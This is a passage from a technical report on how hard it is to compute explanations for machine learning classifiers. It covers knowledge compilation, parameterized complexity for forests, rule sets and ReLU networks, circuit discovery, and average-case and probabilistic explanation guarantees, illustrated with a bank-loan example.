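There are 2²⁵⁶ possible images, or about 10⁷⁷, too many to compute these averages by testing each one. Shi and colleagues start with a circuit for the set of all accepted images and keep only the images that stay in the set whichever single pixel is flipped. They count the images left and repeat the step until none remain. On the two-of-three model, the first circuit covers four inputs. Only (1,1,1) remains after the first step and nothing remains after the second, so three accepted inputs have a minimum change of 1 and one has a minimum change of 2.

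The two networks for ones and twos share an architecture and differ only in the random seed for training, yet their compiled sizes differ by a factor of six. They also differ in how easily changing a few pixels alters their output. But almost all of the 2²⁵⁶ possible images are noise, so the averages for real test images are more relevant. These were 4.47 and 2.61, a much smaller gap.

In the compiled network for zeros and ones, Shi and colleagues also found that three white pixels were a sufficient reason for classifying one image as a zero. They could fill in the other pixels so that the picture looked like a one, and the network still classified it as a zero. Most pixels can push the decision in only one direction, and a block of pixels near the middle never affects the output because the final decision does not depend on the one second-layer neuron that uses them. A SAT solver could check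 each of these facts separately, but computing the average minimum change requires counting, which it is not designed to do.

### Larger models since 2020

More recent work has compiled larger classifiers of other kinds. A Bayesian network classifier uses linked probability tables to find the most probable class for an input. Zhang and Darwiche (2026), in *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers*, compile these classifiers by going through the features in groups and stopping as soon as the values chosen so far settle the class. With a limit of four hours per problem, their method finished 492 of 554 problems with 13 to 30 features, compared with 166 for the best earlier method.

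Four of the hardest problems came from the same network and had the same 22 features, but each had a different variable to predict. All four had 4,194,304 possible inputs, but the smallest circuit had 5 nodes and took 12 seconds to compile, while the largest had 2,894 nodes and took 32 minutes. The earlier method took between three and eight hours for each problem.

For random forests, Ji and Darwiche first build a circuit that sorts the votes. Its basic part takes two votes and outputs their OR and their AND, which are the larger and the smaller of the two. Combining these parts sorts all the votes from largest to smallest, so with eight trees, the fourth output is 1 exactly when at least four trees vote for the class. This circuit is always small, but queries on it can be as hard as on the forest. To make queries fast, the compiler has to replace every OR and AND with an operation on decision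 graphs, and Ji and Darwiche have no useful bound on how long that takes.

They also tested an older method that turns a forest into a single decision diagram.

| Dataset | Features | Trees | Nodes in the forest | Nodes in the sorting circuit | Nodes in the decision diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mofn-3-7-10 | 10 | 100 | 2,904 | 4,100 | 15 |
| phoneme | 5 | 100 | 2,870 | 6,199 | 1,410,646 |
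| appendicitis | 7 | 50 | 630 | 1,792 | 1,118,961 |

The first two forests are almost the same size, but one diagram is about 94,000 times larger than the other, probably because the phoneme data have continuous features, which the trees can compare with many different thresholds. Ji and Darwiche acknowledge that solver-based methods can handle forests with more trees, and that compilation requires more computation. However, compilation provides every reason for a decision instead of one.

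### What success and failure prove

The main objection to compilation is that the result can be exponentially large, and nobody knows in advance whether it will be. The clause network shows that no preprocessing method can avoid this for all networks, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. In practice, 62 of Zhang and Darwiche's 554 problems did not finish in four hours. Neither the number of features nor the size of a forest reliably predicts the outcome, so a bank could spend a week compiling its model without getting a usable result.

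A defender can reply that a successful compilation gives a guarantee about that particular model. If the bank's model compiles to a diagram with 2,000 nodes, every sufficiency check and every completion count takes at most 2,000 node visits for any possible applicant. Timing a solver on past applications cannot give such a guarantee, and neither can a hardness theorem about the model's class.

A failed compilation proves much less than a successful one. If a compiler runs out of memory, another feature order or kind of circuit might still have worked. Even a finished diagram with a million nodes shows only that no smaller ordered diagram exists for that feature order. The final result may also be small while the intermediate steps are too large to store. For a single perceptron, Abío and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the finished diagram.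 It records the range of remaining thresholds for which a node is correct, so it can reuse the node without building duplicates first. For networks and forests, the compiler has to combine many such diagrams, and the intermediate results can be much larger than the final one.

The certificate also stops being valid when the model changes. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) works in the opposite direction, learning a logical circuit from data and then converting it exactly into a ReLU network. The network starts out with a known logical form, but further training may not preserve it. A bank that retrains its model every month would have to recompile it each time, and a small compiled form one month does not guarantee a small one the next.

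## The case for measuring structure: number of trees, depth, explanation size

A bank can count the trees in its forest or the layers in its network without running a solver or a compiler, and it can choose both numbers before training. If a small enough number guaranteed fast explanations, the guarantee would still hold after every monthly retraining.

Parameterized complexity is a way to look for guarantees of this kind. It assigns a number k to each instance of a problem and tracks how running time depends separately on k and the input size n. Textbooks call k the parameter, but this report calls it a structural measure to avoid confusion with a model's trained parameters. It can describe the model, like the number of trees, or the answer, like the number of features in an explanation. The analysis is still worst-case, but it takes the maximum running time over models that share a value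 of k instead of over the whole class.

### How running time can depend on a measure

A query is **fixed-parameter tractable (FPT)** if some algorithm answers it in at most f(k) · nᶜ steps, where k is the parameter, n is the input size, c is a constant and f is any computable function. One example is minimum change on the vertex-cover networks from the section on model classes, where k is the number of flipped features. At least one end of any uncovered edge must flip, so the algorithm picks such an edge, tries each end in turn, and repeats with k − 1 flips left. This explores at most 2ᵏ combinations, and Barceló and colleagues give the running time for vertex cover as 2ᵏ times the size of the graph. With 1,000 vertices and k = 10, there are at most 1,024 combinations to try, compared with about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten vertices.

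**XP.** A query is in XP if some algorithm answers it in n^f(k) steps, which is polynomial for each fixed k, though the exponent can grow with k. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) shows that minimum change is in XP for every kind of model that runs in polynomial time. The algorithm flips every set of at most k features and runs the model each time. With 30 features and at most three flips, this takes 4,525 runs, however large the network. With 784 pixels, it takes about 80 million runs for at most three flips and 2.5 trillion for at most five.

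A query is **W[1]-hard** if the clique problem, which asks whether a graph has k vertices that are all adjacent to one another, reduces to it. The query's k may depend on the clique problem's k but not on the size of the graph. Most theorists believe that clique has no FPT algorithm, in which case no W[1]-hard query has one either. Minimum change on random forests is W[1]-hard when k is the number of flipped features, so the exponent in the XP algorithm probably has to grow with k. The classes W[2], W[3] and so on lie above W[1], and all of them are inside XP.

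A query is **para-NP-hard** if it remains NP-hard when k is a constant. Unless P = NP, no algorithm solves such a query in n^f(k) steps. Minimum change on ensembles of linear models is para-NP-hard when k is the number of models, because it is NP-hard with only two models. An analogous label for coNP covers sufficiency checks.

### Many small trees

Ordyniak and colleagues prove that a forest can be hard to explain even when none of its trees has more than two tests.

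Their forest has one feature per vertex of a graph, and it accepts when the input contains at least k vertices and they are all adjacent to one another. For each pair of non-adjacent vertices, the forest has n identical trees, where n is now the number of vertices in the graph. These trees vote no if the input contains both vertices and yes otherwise. Each vertex also has one tree that votes yes if the input contains it. Trees that always vote no raise the number of yes votes needed for a majority to the number of pair trees plus k.

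For the cycle of five vertices and k = 3, five pairs of vertices are not adjacent, which gives 25 pair trees. Adding the 5 vertex trees and 25 constant trees makes a forest of 55 trees, which needs 28 votes to accept.

| Features set to 1 | Yes votes from pair trees | Yes votes from vertex trees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 1 and 2 | 25 | 2 | 27 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 20 | 3 | 23 |

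The cycle has no three mutually adjacent vertices, so the forest rejects every input and the empty set is a sufficient reason. If we added an edge between 1 and 3, there would be 20 pair trees and a threshold of 23, and vertices 1, 2 and 3 would get exactly 23 votes. The empty set would then no longer be a sufficient reason, and the minimum change from the all-zeros input would be 3.

A fast sufficiency check for such forests would therefore solve the clique problem quickly. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* extends the negative result to finding minimum sufficient reasons, counting completions and computing Shapley values, and to ensembles of linear models or networks of constant size. Each member of these ensembles is trivial to explain, so the difficulty comes from combining their votes.

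### A few trees

Limiting the number of trees helps because a few trees can be merged into one. Ordyniak and colleagues replace every leaf of the first tree with a copy of the second, then every leaf of the result with a copy of the third, and so on. Each path in the merged tree corresponds to one leaf from each original tree, and the leaf at its end gets their majority label. The merged tree computes the same function as the forest, so the fast algorithms for single trees apply to it.

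The two-of-three forest has three trees with one test each. Merging them gives a tree with 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 leaves, one for each input, and four of these leaves accept.

An ensemble of k trees with m leaves each has up to mᵏ combinations of leaves. With 8 leaves per tree, a computer can handle the roughly 10⁹ combinations from 10 trees, but not the roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰ from 100 trees. The number of trees matters far more than their size. A forest with 80 leaves has about a billion combinations if they are split among ten trees, but only 1,600 if they are split evenly between two. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* therefore recommends fewer, deeper trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter.

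Merging also works for boosted trees, because the last leaf can take its label from the sum of the scores along the path. It works for forests that average probabilities as well, a case that the SAT encoding of Izza and Marques-Silva does not cover.

Ordyniak and colleagues use another reduction from clique to show that a better algorithm is unlikely to avoid having k in the exponent. They divide the graph's vertices into k groups, with no edges inside a group, and look for a clique with one vertex from each. Every pair of groups gets a tree that votes yes if the input contains exactly one vertex from each of the two groups and those vertices are adjacent. Constant trees that vote no ensure that the forest accepts only if all the pair trees vote yes. For example, four groups give six pair trees and five constant trees, so the forest needs six of the 11 votes to accept. The number of trees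 depends only on k, although their size grows with the graph. An FPT algorithm for such forests would therefore give an FPT algorithm for clique.

If every tree has at most 8 leaves, the bound 8ᵏ no longer depends on n, so the queries become FPT. But the bound for 100 trees is still about 2 × 10⁹⁰. FPT describes how the time grows with n and does not guarantee that f(k) is small.

Ordyniak and colleagues prove a stronger theorem with the same weakness. All their explanation problems, including minimum sufficient reasons, are FPT when the measure combines the number of trees with the number of leaves that carry the rarer label in each tree. A tree with 1,000 leaves, only four of which accept, would count as 4. The proof translates the forest into a logical circuit and applies a general theorem about circuits of small width, where small width means, roughly, that the wiring is close to a tree.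 For ten trees with four rare leaves each, their bound on the width is 3 × 2⁴⁰, or about 3.3 trillion, and the running time depends on this width. The theorem settles the problem's complexity class but gives the bank no useful guarantee about the running time for a forest of that size.

### Two linear models

Ensembles of linear models behave very differently. The proof in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a list of whole numbers add up exactly to a target T. It builds two perceptrons with one feature per number. One accepts when the chosen numbers add up to less than T, and the other accepts when they add up to more than T. The ensemble accepts if at least one of its two members does, so it rejects only when the total is exactly T. (If acceptance required more than half the votes, a third perceptron that always accepts would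 have the same effect.)

With the numbers 4, 6 and 10 and a target of 8, no subset sums to the target, so the ensemble accepts every input and the empty set is a sufficient reason. With a target of 10, the ensemble rejects the inputs representing the subsets {4, 6} and {10}, so the empty set is not sufficient. Each perceptron is easy to explain by ranking its features, but a fast sufficiency check for pairs of perceptrons would give a fast solution to subset sum.

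This is hard only when the weights are large numbers. If they are small whole numbers, a decision diagram can track both totals, just as it tracks one total for a single perceptron, and the check is fast again. So the theorem does not make every pair of linear models hard to explain, and a bank with two heavily rounded models could still run the check quickly.

The two kinds of ensemble compare as follows when the measure is the number of members.

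| Query | Decision trees | Linear models |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency check | polynomial for any fixed number | coNP-hard with two |
| Minimum change | polynomial for any fixed number | NP-hard with two |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-hard with one | Σ₂ᵖ-hard with five |
| Completion count | polynomial for any fixed number | #P-hard with one |
| Shapley values | polynomial for any fixed number | #P-hard with one |

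The result for Shapley values assumes that the features are statistically independent. Finding a minimum sufficient reason is hard even for a single tree, but fixing the number of trees still makes it easier. When the number is fixed, an algorithm can list in polynomial time all the minimal sets of features that could change the decision. A SAT solver can then look for the smallest set that includes at least one feature from each of those sets. For linear models, a polynomial number of solver calls is not always enough unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

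### Rules that overlap

Rule-based models look even simpler than trees. A decision list is a sequence of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies determines the output. The rules in a decision set have no order. If any of them applies, the output is one class, and otherwise it is the other.

Ordyniak and colleagues find that both are harder to explain than decision trees. A decision set with three conditions per rule is a formula that is true when all the conditions of at least one rule hold. The empty set of features suffices to explain a positive decision exactly when this formula is always true, and deciding whether it is always true is coNP-complete. In a tree, every input reaches exactly one leaf, so an algorithm can check the leaves one by one. Rules can overlap, so they have to be considered together to determine whether some input satisfies none of them.

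Short rules do help with one query if the change is also small. Suppose a bank uses this list:

1. If the applicant has missed payments and has no savings, reject.
2. If the applicant has a high income, accept.
3. Otherwise, reject.

An applicant with missed payments, no savings and a low income is rejected by rule 1. Only rule 2 accepts, so the income has to change. Rule 1 would still apply first, so one of its two conditions also has to fail, and the minimum change is 2. In general, the algorithm picks a rule with the desired outcome, makes its conditions true, and then makes a condition fail in each earlier rule that still applies. If rules have at most a conditions, there are at most a ways to do this for each earlier rule, so k flips lead to at most aᵏ combinations per target rule. With three conditions and four flips, this is 81. The query is therefore FPT in the maximum rule length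 a and the number of flips k combined.

Ordyniak and colleagues count 2,304 combinations of problem and measures. The table below lists the main results for ensembles, with "hard" meaning NP-hard or coNP-hard.

| What is small | Forests | Ensembles of decision sets or lists |
|---|---|---|
| Each member | hard with two tests per tree | hard with one two-condition rule and a default |
| The number of members | polynomial for any fixed number, except for minimum sufficient reasons | hard with one member |
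| Both the number and the size of the members | FPT | FPT |
| The change | polynomial for any fixed size, but W[1]-hard | polynomial for any fixed size, but W[2]-hard for a single set or list |
| The sufficient reason | hard at size zero | hard at size zero with one member |

They also test whether it helps if every tree tests the features in the same order, as an ordered decision diagram does. This changes none of their complexity classifications, which they find surprising because ordered trees are much more restricted.

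### Short explanations

The last two rows of the table concern explanation size. This measure is attractive because people can only read short explanations, so a bank could look only for reasons with at most three features.

This works for a single decision tree because the sufficiency check is fast, so an algorithm can test every set of at most k features. With 50 features, there are 20,875 sets of one to three features, but about 13.4 billion sets of one to ten.

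Here too, the exponent probably has to grow with k. Finding a minimum sufficient reason for a tree is W[2]-hard because it can encode the hitting set problem, in which we must find at most k elements that include at least one from each set in a collection. Ordyniak and colleagues build a tree that accepts only one input per set, with 1s at exactly the elements of that set. For the sets {1, 2} and {2, 3}, it accepts (1,1,0) and (0,1,1) and rejects everything else. To guarantee that (0,0,0) is rejected, we have to fix at least one feature from each set at 0. Feature 2 belongs to both sets, so fixing it alone is a sufficient reason.

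For forests and rule-based models, limiting the size of a sufficient reason does not help, because even checking whether the empty set suffices is coNP-hard. Limiting the size of a change to the input does help, because one run of the model confirms that a particular change works, while a sufficient reason has to hold for all possible values of the remaining features.

Explanation size also matters for the global problem of finding the shortest combination of feature values that guarantees a given class for every input containing it. For single trees, Ordyniak and colleagues prove that this problem, parameterized by explanation size, is in XP but W[1]-hard. They do not know whether it is NP-hard, which is unusual. A polynomial-time algorithm would still be very surprising, since it would imply that FPT equals W[1].

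### Six layers against thirty-six

Many people believe that deep networks are harder to interpret than shallow ones. Ordinary complexity classes cannot express this difference, because minimum change is already NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer.

Barceló and colleagues therefore use a finer scale called the W(Maj) hierarchy. Its levels correspond to logical circuits of increasing depth, built from gates that output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. The structural measure k is the number of flipped features, and the network's depth determines the level. They prove that for every t ≥ 1, the minimum-change problem for networks with 3t + 3 layers is hard for level t and belongs to level 3t + 7.

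For t = 1, this puts 6-layer networks at level 10 or below. For t = 11, 36-layer networks are hard for level 11. If higher levels really contain harder problems, 6-layer networks are strictly more c-interpretable than 36-layer networks for this query.

The gap between 6 and 36 layers is large because the two bounds are far apart. Networks with 12 layers, for example, are hard for level 3 and belong to level 16, so the theorem does not separate them from networks with 6 layers. The theorem also assumes that the number of digits in each weight is at most logarithmic in the number of neurons, and that the hierarchy is strict, which nobody has proved.

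The result is evidence for the common belief but a weak guide to practice. Trying all sets of at most k features takes the same number of runs at either depth, and each run of the deeper network takes only a little longer. Neither class has a known FPT algorithm. A bank that chose 6 layers instead of 36 for this reason would not get a faster way to find minimum changes.

### Circuits inside a network

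The same kind of analysis applies to explanations that refer to a network's neurons instead of its input features. Researchers in inner interpretability look for circuits, small groups of neurons responsible for some behaviour. These circuits are parts of a trained network, unlike the logical circuits that compilers produce. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, formulate these searches as precise queries about ReLU networks. The results below concern the network's behaviour on one input or a given set of inputs.

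| Query | What to find or decide | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | at most k neurons that reproduce the output without the others | NP-complete |
| Ablation | at most k neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete |
| Clamping | at most k neurons that change the output when set to a given value | NP-complete |
| Patching | at most k neurons that, with their activations copied from another input, produce that input's output | NP-complete |
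| Necessary circuit | at most k neurons that include at least one from every sufficient circuit | NP-hard |
| Robustness | whether removing any k neurons from a given set H leaves the output unchanged | coNP-complete |
| Concept neurons | neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another | polynomial time |
| Quasi-minimal circuit | a sufficient circuit with one neuron whose removal breaks it | polynomial time |

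Adolfi and colleagues then ask whether the hard queries become FPT when several measures are small at once. The first five probably do not, because they remain W[1]-hard, or W[2]-hard for patching, even when the network's depth, number of output neurons and largest weight are combined with the size of the circuit. The query for sufficient circuits remains hard even when the number of input neurons, the largest bias, and the circuit's own depth and width are added.

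The network's width is missing from these combinations because depth and width together limit the total number of neurons, and a small network has few subsets to try. The hard networks in these proofs must therefore have wide layers.

Searching for very small circuits is still possible. A network with 1,000 neurons has about 167 million sets of at most three neurons, and testing each set on one input takes one run. For circuits of ten neurons, there are about as many sets as there are sets of ten vertices in the graph above, which is too many to test.

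Robustness is FPT in the size of H, since an algorithm can run the network once with each subset of H removed. If H has 20 neurons, this takes about a million runs for one input. The corresponding result for all possible inputs also requires few input neurons.

A quasi-minimal circuit is easy to find because it only has to contain one neuron known to be indispensable. You can find one by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes. The neurons left just before the change are a sufficient circuit, and the last neuron removed is the indispensable one, called the breaking point. This takes at most one run per neuron, but the circuit may still contain many unnecessary neurons.

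The same procedure finds subset-minimal reasons for input features but not subset-minimal circuits. Fixing more features never makes a sufficient reason insufficient, but adding neurons to a sufficient circuit can make it insufficient. Suppose two neurons both output 1, the output layer adds the first and subtracts the second, and the network accepts if the result is at least 0. The full network accepts with a total of 0. Without the first neuron, the total is −1 and it rejects. Without either neuron, the total is 0 and it accepts again. A neuron that seems indispensable can therefore become unnecessary once another is removed.

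Adolfi and colleagues use this distinction to explain the mixed results of existing tools. An automated method from Conmy and colleagues (2023) removes components one at a time when this has little effect on the network's behaviour. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the NP-hard queries in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would explain why some circuits look right in some tests but contain unnecessary components or fail on other inputs.

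### What a measure can predict about one model

A small value of the right measure gives the bank a guaranteed limit on computation. If the bank limits its forest to five trees with 16 leaves each, the merged tree has at most 1,048,576 leaves, and every sufficiency check and minimum change on it takes at most a few million steps. This holds for any training data and any applicant, and the bank knows it before training. Neither a solver's past running times nor a successful compilation provides this guarantee. Limiting the forest may reduce accuracy, which the bank would have to measure.

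A large number of trees shows very little about how hard a forest is to explain. A hundred identical trees with m leaves each have the same explanations as one tree, but merging them without checking for contradictions gives m¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves. The same thing can happen to a lesser degree in real forests, because many combinations contradict each other, for example by requiring a feature to be both 0 and 1. With 20 binary features, the merged tree needs at most 2²⁰ leaves after removing such contradictions, even if the forest has 1,000 trees.

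The experiments of Izza and Marques-Silva show how far the bound can be from the actual running time. All their forests had 100 trees, but some took over a hundred times as long to explain as others, so the number of trees cannot account for the difference. The number of leaf combinations does not account for it either. Judging by node counts, the letter forest has up to about 10²³⁵ combinations and the karhunen forest up to about 10¹⁵⁰, but the letter forest took less time to explain.

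Fewer measures are useful for neural networks. A small number of input features helps, because an algorithm can then run the network on every possible input. If a bank's network uses 20 yes-or-no answers from an application form, the bank can explain every decision exactly with about a million runs, whatever the network's depth or weights. Small depth and small weights do not help, as the vertex-cover networks show.

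## Whether trained models resemble the hard cases

Every hardness proof so far uses models constructed for the proof. In the vertex-cover networks, for example, the weights encode a graph. A bank's network gets its weights from an optimiser that adjusts them in small steps to fit past decisions, a process that isn't designed to encode a hard problem. If training almost never produces models like those in the proofs, the theorems could be true but irrelevant to the bank.

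Training alone does not rule out the hard cases, though, because explanation queries depend only on the function that a network computes. Suppose a museum puts cameras at the junctions of its corridors, where each camera watches every corridor that meets its junction, and trains a network to judge whether a set of cameras watches every corridor. The correct rule is the vertex-cover rule, so if training succeeds on every input, the minimum change from "no cameras" is the smallest number of cameras that can watch every corridor, whatever weights the optimiser finds.

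The museum's smallest cover may still be easy to find. If the corridors form a rectangular grid, we can colour the junctions like a chessboard so that every corridor joins a black junction to a white one, and a fast algorithm finds the smallest cover for any graph that can be coloured this way. The dispute is therefore about which functions people train models to compute, and whether those functions have structure that the hard cases lack.

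### Random inputs and random weights

Average-case analysis replaces the maximum running time with the average over a probability distribution on inputs, and the two can be very different. If an algorithm takes one step on all but one of 1,048,576 equally likely inputs and 1,048,576 steps on the last, its worst case is over a million steps and its average is about two.

An explanation query has a model and an input, and we can average over either.

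| Analysis | Model | Input |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | the hardest | the hardest |
| Average over inputs | the hardest, or one fixed model | random |
| Average over weights | random | the hardest |
| Smoothed | the hardest, plus small random noise | the hardest |

Smoothed analysis, in the last row, lets an opponent choose the instance and then adds a little random noise to its numbers. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced it in 2001 to explain why the simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice even though it can take exponential time. The bad instances depend on exact coincidences between numbers, which the noise destroys.

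The vertex-cover networks tolerate a little noise in their weights and biases. If the output neuron has a bias of 1/2, a cover produces a total of 1/2 and any other set produces −1/2 or less. On the cycle of five vertices, shifting every weight and bias by up to 0.01, including the weights that are 0, moves the total by less than 0.4, so the network still computes the same function. The tolerance shrinks as the graph grows, but only polynomially. In smoothed analysis, an algorithm is fast if its expected time is polynomial in the size of the instance and in 1 divided by the noise level. An algorithm for minimum change that was fast in this sense would therefore solve vertex cover in expected polynomial time, which would be almost as surprising as P = NP.

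Averaging over weights would address the bank's worry more directly, but there is no agreed distribution to use. The weights of a trained network depend on the data, the architecture, the optimiser, the stopping time and the random seed. If the bank fixes everything except the seed, it gets a well-defined distribution, but only for its own data and at one size. A theorem about how complexity grows needs a distribution for every size, and it isn't obvious what the bank's loan records would look like with ten times as many features. Random initial weights are easy to define at every size, but they describe an untrained network.

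### Guarantees for typical inputs

A distribution over inputs is easier to specify. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) gives an algorithm that works for most inputs of any model with binary features. It only needs to be able to run the model, without access to its weights.

The algorithm looks for a certificate with error ε, which is a set of features such that fixing them and choosing the others by coin flips changes the output with probability at most ε. This is the δ-relevant set of Wäldchen and colleagues with δ = 1 − ε. Blanc and colleagues measure a model by the average size of the minimum sufficient reason over all inputs. Under the rule "accept if feature 1 is 1, or if features 2 and 3 both are", the four inputs where feature 1 is 1 need one feature and the other four need two, so the average is 1.5. The algorithm may fail on a chosen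 share of random inputs. On the rest, it returns a certificate whose size is polynomial in this average, 1/ε and 1 divided by that share. The running time is polynomial in the same quantities and the number of features.

The algorithm follows one path through a decision tree that imitates the model. The whole tree may be far too large to build, since a tree of depth 40 can have about 10¹² leaves, but one input passes through only 40 tests. The algorithm chooses each test by estimating noise sensitivity, which is the chance that the output changes when we redraw each feature at random with some small probability. At each step, it fixes the feature that lowers this chance the most, averaged over the feature's two values. At the end, it samples values for the remaining features to test whether the fixed features form a precise enough explanation, and reports failure if they don't.

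Suppose a model has 100 features and accepts when features 1 and 2 differ. If we redraw each feature with probability 0.1, each one flips with probability 0.05, and the output changes when exactly one of the two flips, which happens 9.5% of the time. Fixing feature 1 lowers this to 5%, because only feature 2 can then change the output. Fixing an irrelevant feature leaves it at 9.5%, so the algorithm chooses features 1 and 2 and finishes. A greedy heuristic in the style of Anchors adds whichever feature most improves the precision of the set. Fixing any one feature leaves the precision at 50%, so the heuristic can't distinguish the two that matter and may add all 98 others first.

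This is consistent with the hardness theorem of Wäldchen and colleagues, because their proof needs only one difficult input per model. In the example given earlier, each of 10 variables was the AND of 7 copies, 10,001 features were padding, and the input to explain was all ones. On a random input, all 10 variables are 0 about 92% of the time, and the padding is practically never all ones. The model therefore gives the same output on about 92% of inputs, and for each of these the empty set is a certificate with error below 10%. Only the rare remaining inputs can be difficult, and the algorithm may fail on them.

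The guarantee still covers every model, including hand-built ones, so it needs no assumption about training. But its polynomial bounds are enormous. For an average reason of two features, a 10% error and a 10% failure rate, the bound on the depth of the best imitating tree is about 4 × 10¹⁸ before constant factors, and the algorithm's own tree may be deeper. The algorithm may do far better in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. The guarantee also assumes uniformly distributed inputs, which can be unrealistic. Random pixels look like static, and a random loan applicant might be 19 years old and retired. Blanc and colleagues think this restriction can be removed, because it comes from the analysis of the tree-learning step and other parts of the proof hold for more general distributions.

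### Averages over a dataset

A bank would prefer to average over its own records. Bassan and colleagues (2026) studied global probabilistic explanations, which do this. When the average is over the rows of a fixed dataset, finding a subset-minimal explanation of this kind takes polynomial time for any model.

The result applies to every model because the computation uses only the model's outputs on those rows. Suppose the bank has 10,000 past applicants with 50 features each. It runs the network once per applicant and stores the decisions. To score a set of features, it groups the applicants who agree on those features and computes how often members of the same group get the same decision. Dropping features one at a time takes at most 1,275 scores, and after the first 10,000 runs, the size of the network no longer affects the computation time.

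A set of features can pass an average threshold and still fail to explain the decision for the people who most want an explanation. Suppose 100 applicants have the same values for the chosen features and the network accepts 95 of them. The features predict the decision with probability 95% for each accepted applicant and 5% for each rejected one. The average is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so the set passes a threshold of 90%, even though it gives the five rejected applicants a reason why the network should have accepted them.

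The bank owes its explanation to one applicant, and explaining a single decision is again hard. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding a subset-minimal set for one decision is NP-hard for networks and tree ensembles, even when the probabilities come from a fixed dataset. They also cite a 2022 theorem by Arenas and others that the problem is NP-hard for a single decision tree with independent features.

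Experiments on trained models are more encouraging for trees than for networks. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* reports that its method handles large trained trees efficiently and that explanations had around seven features for most of the inputs tested. Training in these experiments evidently did not usually produce the kind of trees that make the problem NP-hard.

*Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) tests binarised neural networks, whose weights take only two values, on pairs of handwritten digits. For 0 against 8, the average subset-minimal sufficient reason had 28.8 pixels. Allowing a 1% error cut this to 10.1 pixels, but the computation took about 680 times as long and 11 cases timed out. For 2 against 6, it cut the average from 18.6 to 12.0 pixels and took about 60 times as long. The explanations that allow error are only locally minimal, meaning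 that no single pixel can be removed, which is easier to achieve than subset-minimality under the probabilistic definition. Allowing error therefore made explanations much harder to compute in practice as well, on networks trained on real images.

### Restricting attention to plausible inputs

A sufficient reason must hold for every completion, including unrealistic ones. An explanation of why a picture shows a 0 may need extra pixels just to rule out pictures that show no digit. If we ignored such completions, sufficient reasons could get smaller but not larger, and we might expect them to be easier to find.

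*Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) proves that they can get harder. The paper adds a second model, a detector that outputs 1 for plausible inputs and 0 for the rest. A set of features is then sufficient if every completion that the detector accepts keeps the original decision, and a change counts only if the detector accepts the changed input. The table gives the results for a detector that is a ReLU network.

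| Query | Decision diagrams: alone, with detector | Perceptrons: alone, with detector |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | P, NP-complete | P, NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete, Σ₂ᵖ-complete | P, Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Completion count | polynomial time, #P-complete | #P-complete, #P-complete |

The proof encodes the hard problem in the detector. Suppose we want the smallest change to an input x that changes a network N's output. We build a decision tree that accepts only x, with one test per feature, and a detector that accepts an input as plausible when N's output on it differs from N's output on x. Any change to x alters the tree's decision, so the nearest plausible change is the nearest input on which N's output differs. Explaining this trivial tree is then as hard as explaining N.

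Amir and colleagues show that minimum change is NP-complete for a perceptron even when the detector is another perceptron rather than a network. Suppose three features are worth 4, 6 and 7 points, a bank accepts applicants with at least 10 points, and its detector flags totals above 10 as implausible. An applicant with 0 points needs exactly 10, so the only valid change is to add the features worth 4 and 6. Adding the features with the largest weights first, which works for a single perceptron, would choose 7 and 6, and the detector would flag the total of 13. With many features and large point values, finding a valid change is the subset-sum problem again.

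When the classifier and the detector are both decision trees, including the detector adds a modest amount of computation. We can attach a copy of the detector to every leaf of the classifier, so two trees with 100 leaves each give one tree with at most 10,000 leaves. Each leaf of the combined tree records both the decision and whether the input is plausible, and the sufficiency check still visits each node at most once.

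The difficulty of a query therefore depends more on how the plausible inputs are described than on how many inputs are excluded. If the bank considers only its 10,000 past applicants plausible, one pass over the list is enough to answer any sufficiency check. A neural detector that accepts one completion in a million excludes almost everything, but a solver still has to find the completions it accepts. The result is therefore compatible with the fast algorithm for datasets. The hard detectors in these proofs are hand-built too, and Amir and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case and may change for particular parameters. Their theorem shows that restricting queries to realistic inputs does not automatically make them easy, but it does not establish that a detector trained on loan data would make them hard.

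Keeping the implausible inputs can also reveal that a classifier relies on the wrong feature. Wäldchen and colleagues imagine a classifier that should recognise boats but has learned to recognise water. If every plausible picture of a boat includes water, fixing the boat's pixels keeps the prediction the same, so the boat looks like the reason. When the other pixels are random, the prediction stays the same only if the water is fixed. A bank that considers only plausible applicants could similarly miss that its network relies on postcode instead of income.

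### How many activation patterns training produces

Research on the weights themselves has mostly counted linear regions, which is simpler than measuring how hard explanations are to compute. In a ReLU network, each hidden unit is either off, when it outputs 0, or on. The list of which units are on is the activation pattern, and all the inputs with the same pattern form a region on which the network is linear. Queries on one linear region are comparatively easy, so the number of regions is a plausible guide to difficulty.

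In the worst case, the number of linear pieces in a ReLU network grows exponentially with depth. Two ReLUs can fold the interval from 0 to 1 in half, so that the output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Repeating the fold in 20 layers takes 40 units and produces 1,048,576 linear pieces along a single line.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that if the weights and biases are random and satisfy certain conditions, the expected number of regions in a given volume is at most (CN)ᵈ/d!, where N is the number of units, d is the number of input features, and C is a constant. Depth does not appear in the bound. Along a line, the bound gives about one region per unit, so a typical random network with 40 units has about 40 regions, while the folding network has over a million. A unit adds many boundaries to a line only if its value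 crosses the threshold many times, which requires either very large slopes or careful coordination between layers.

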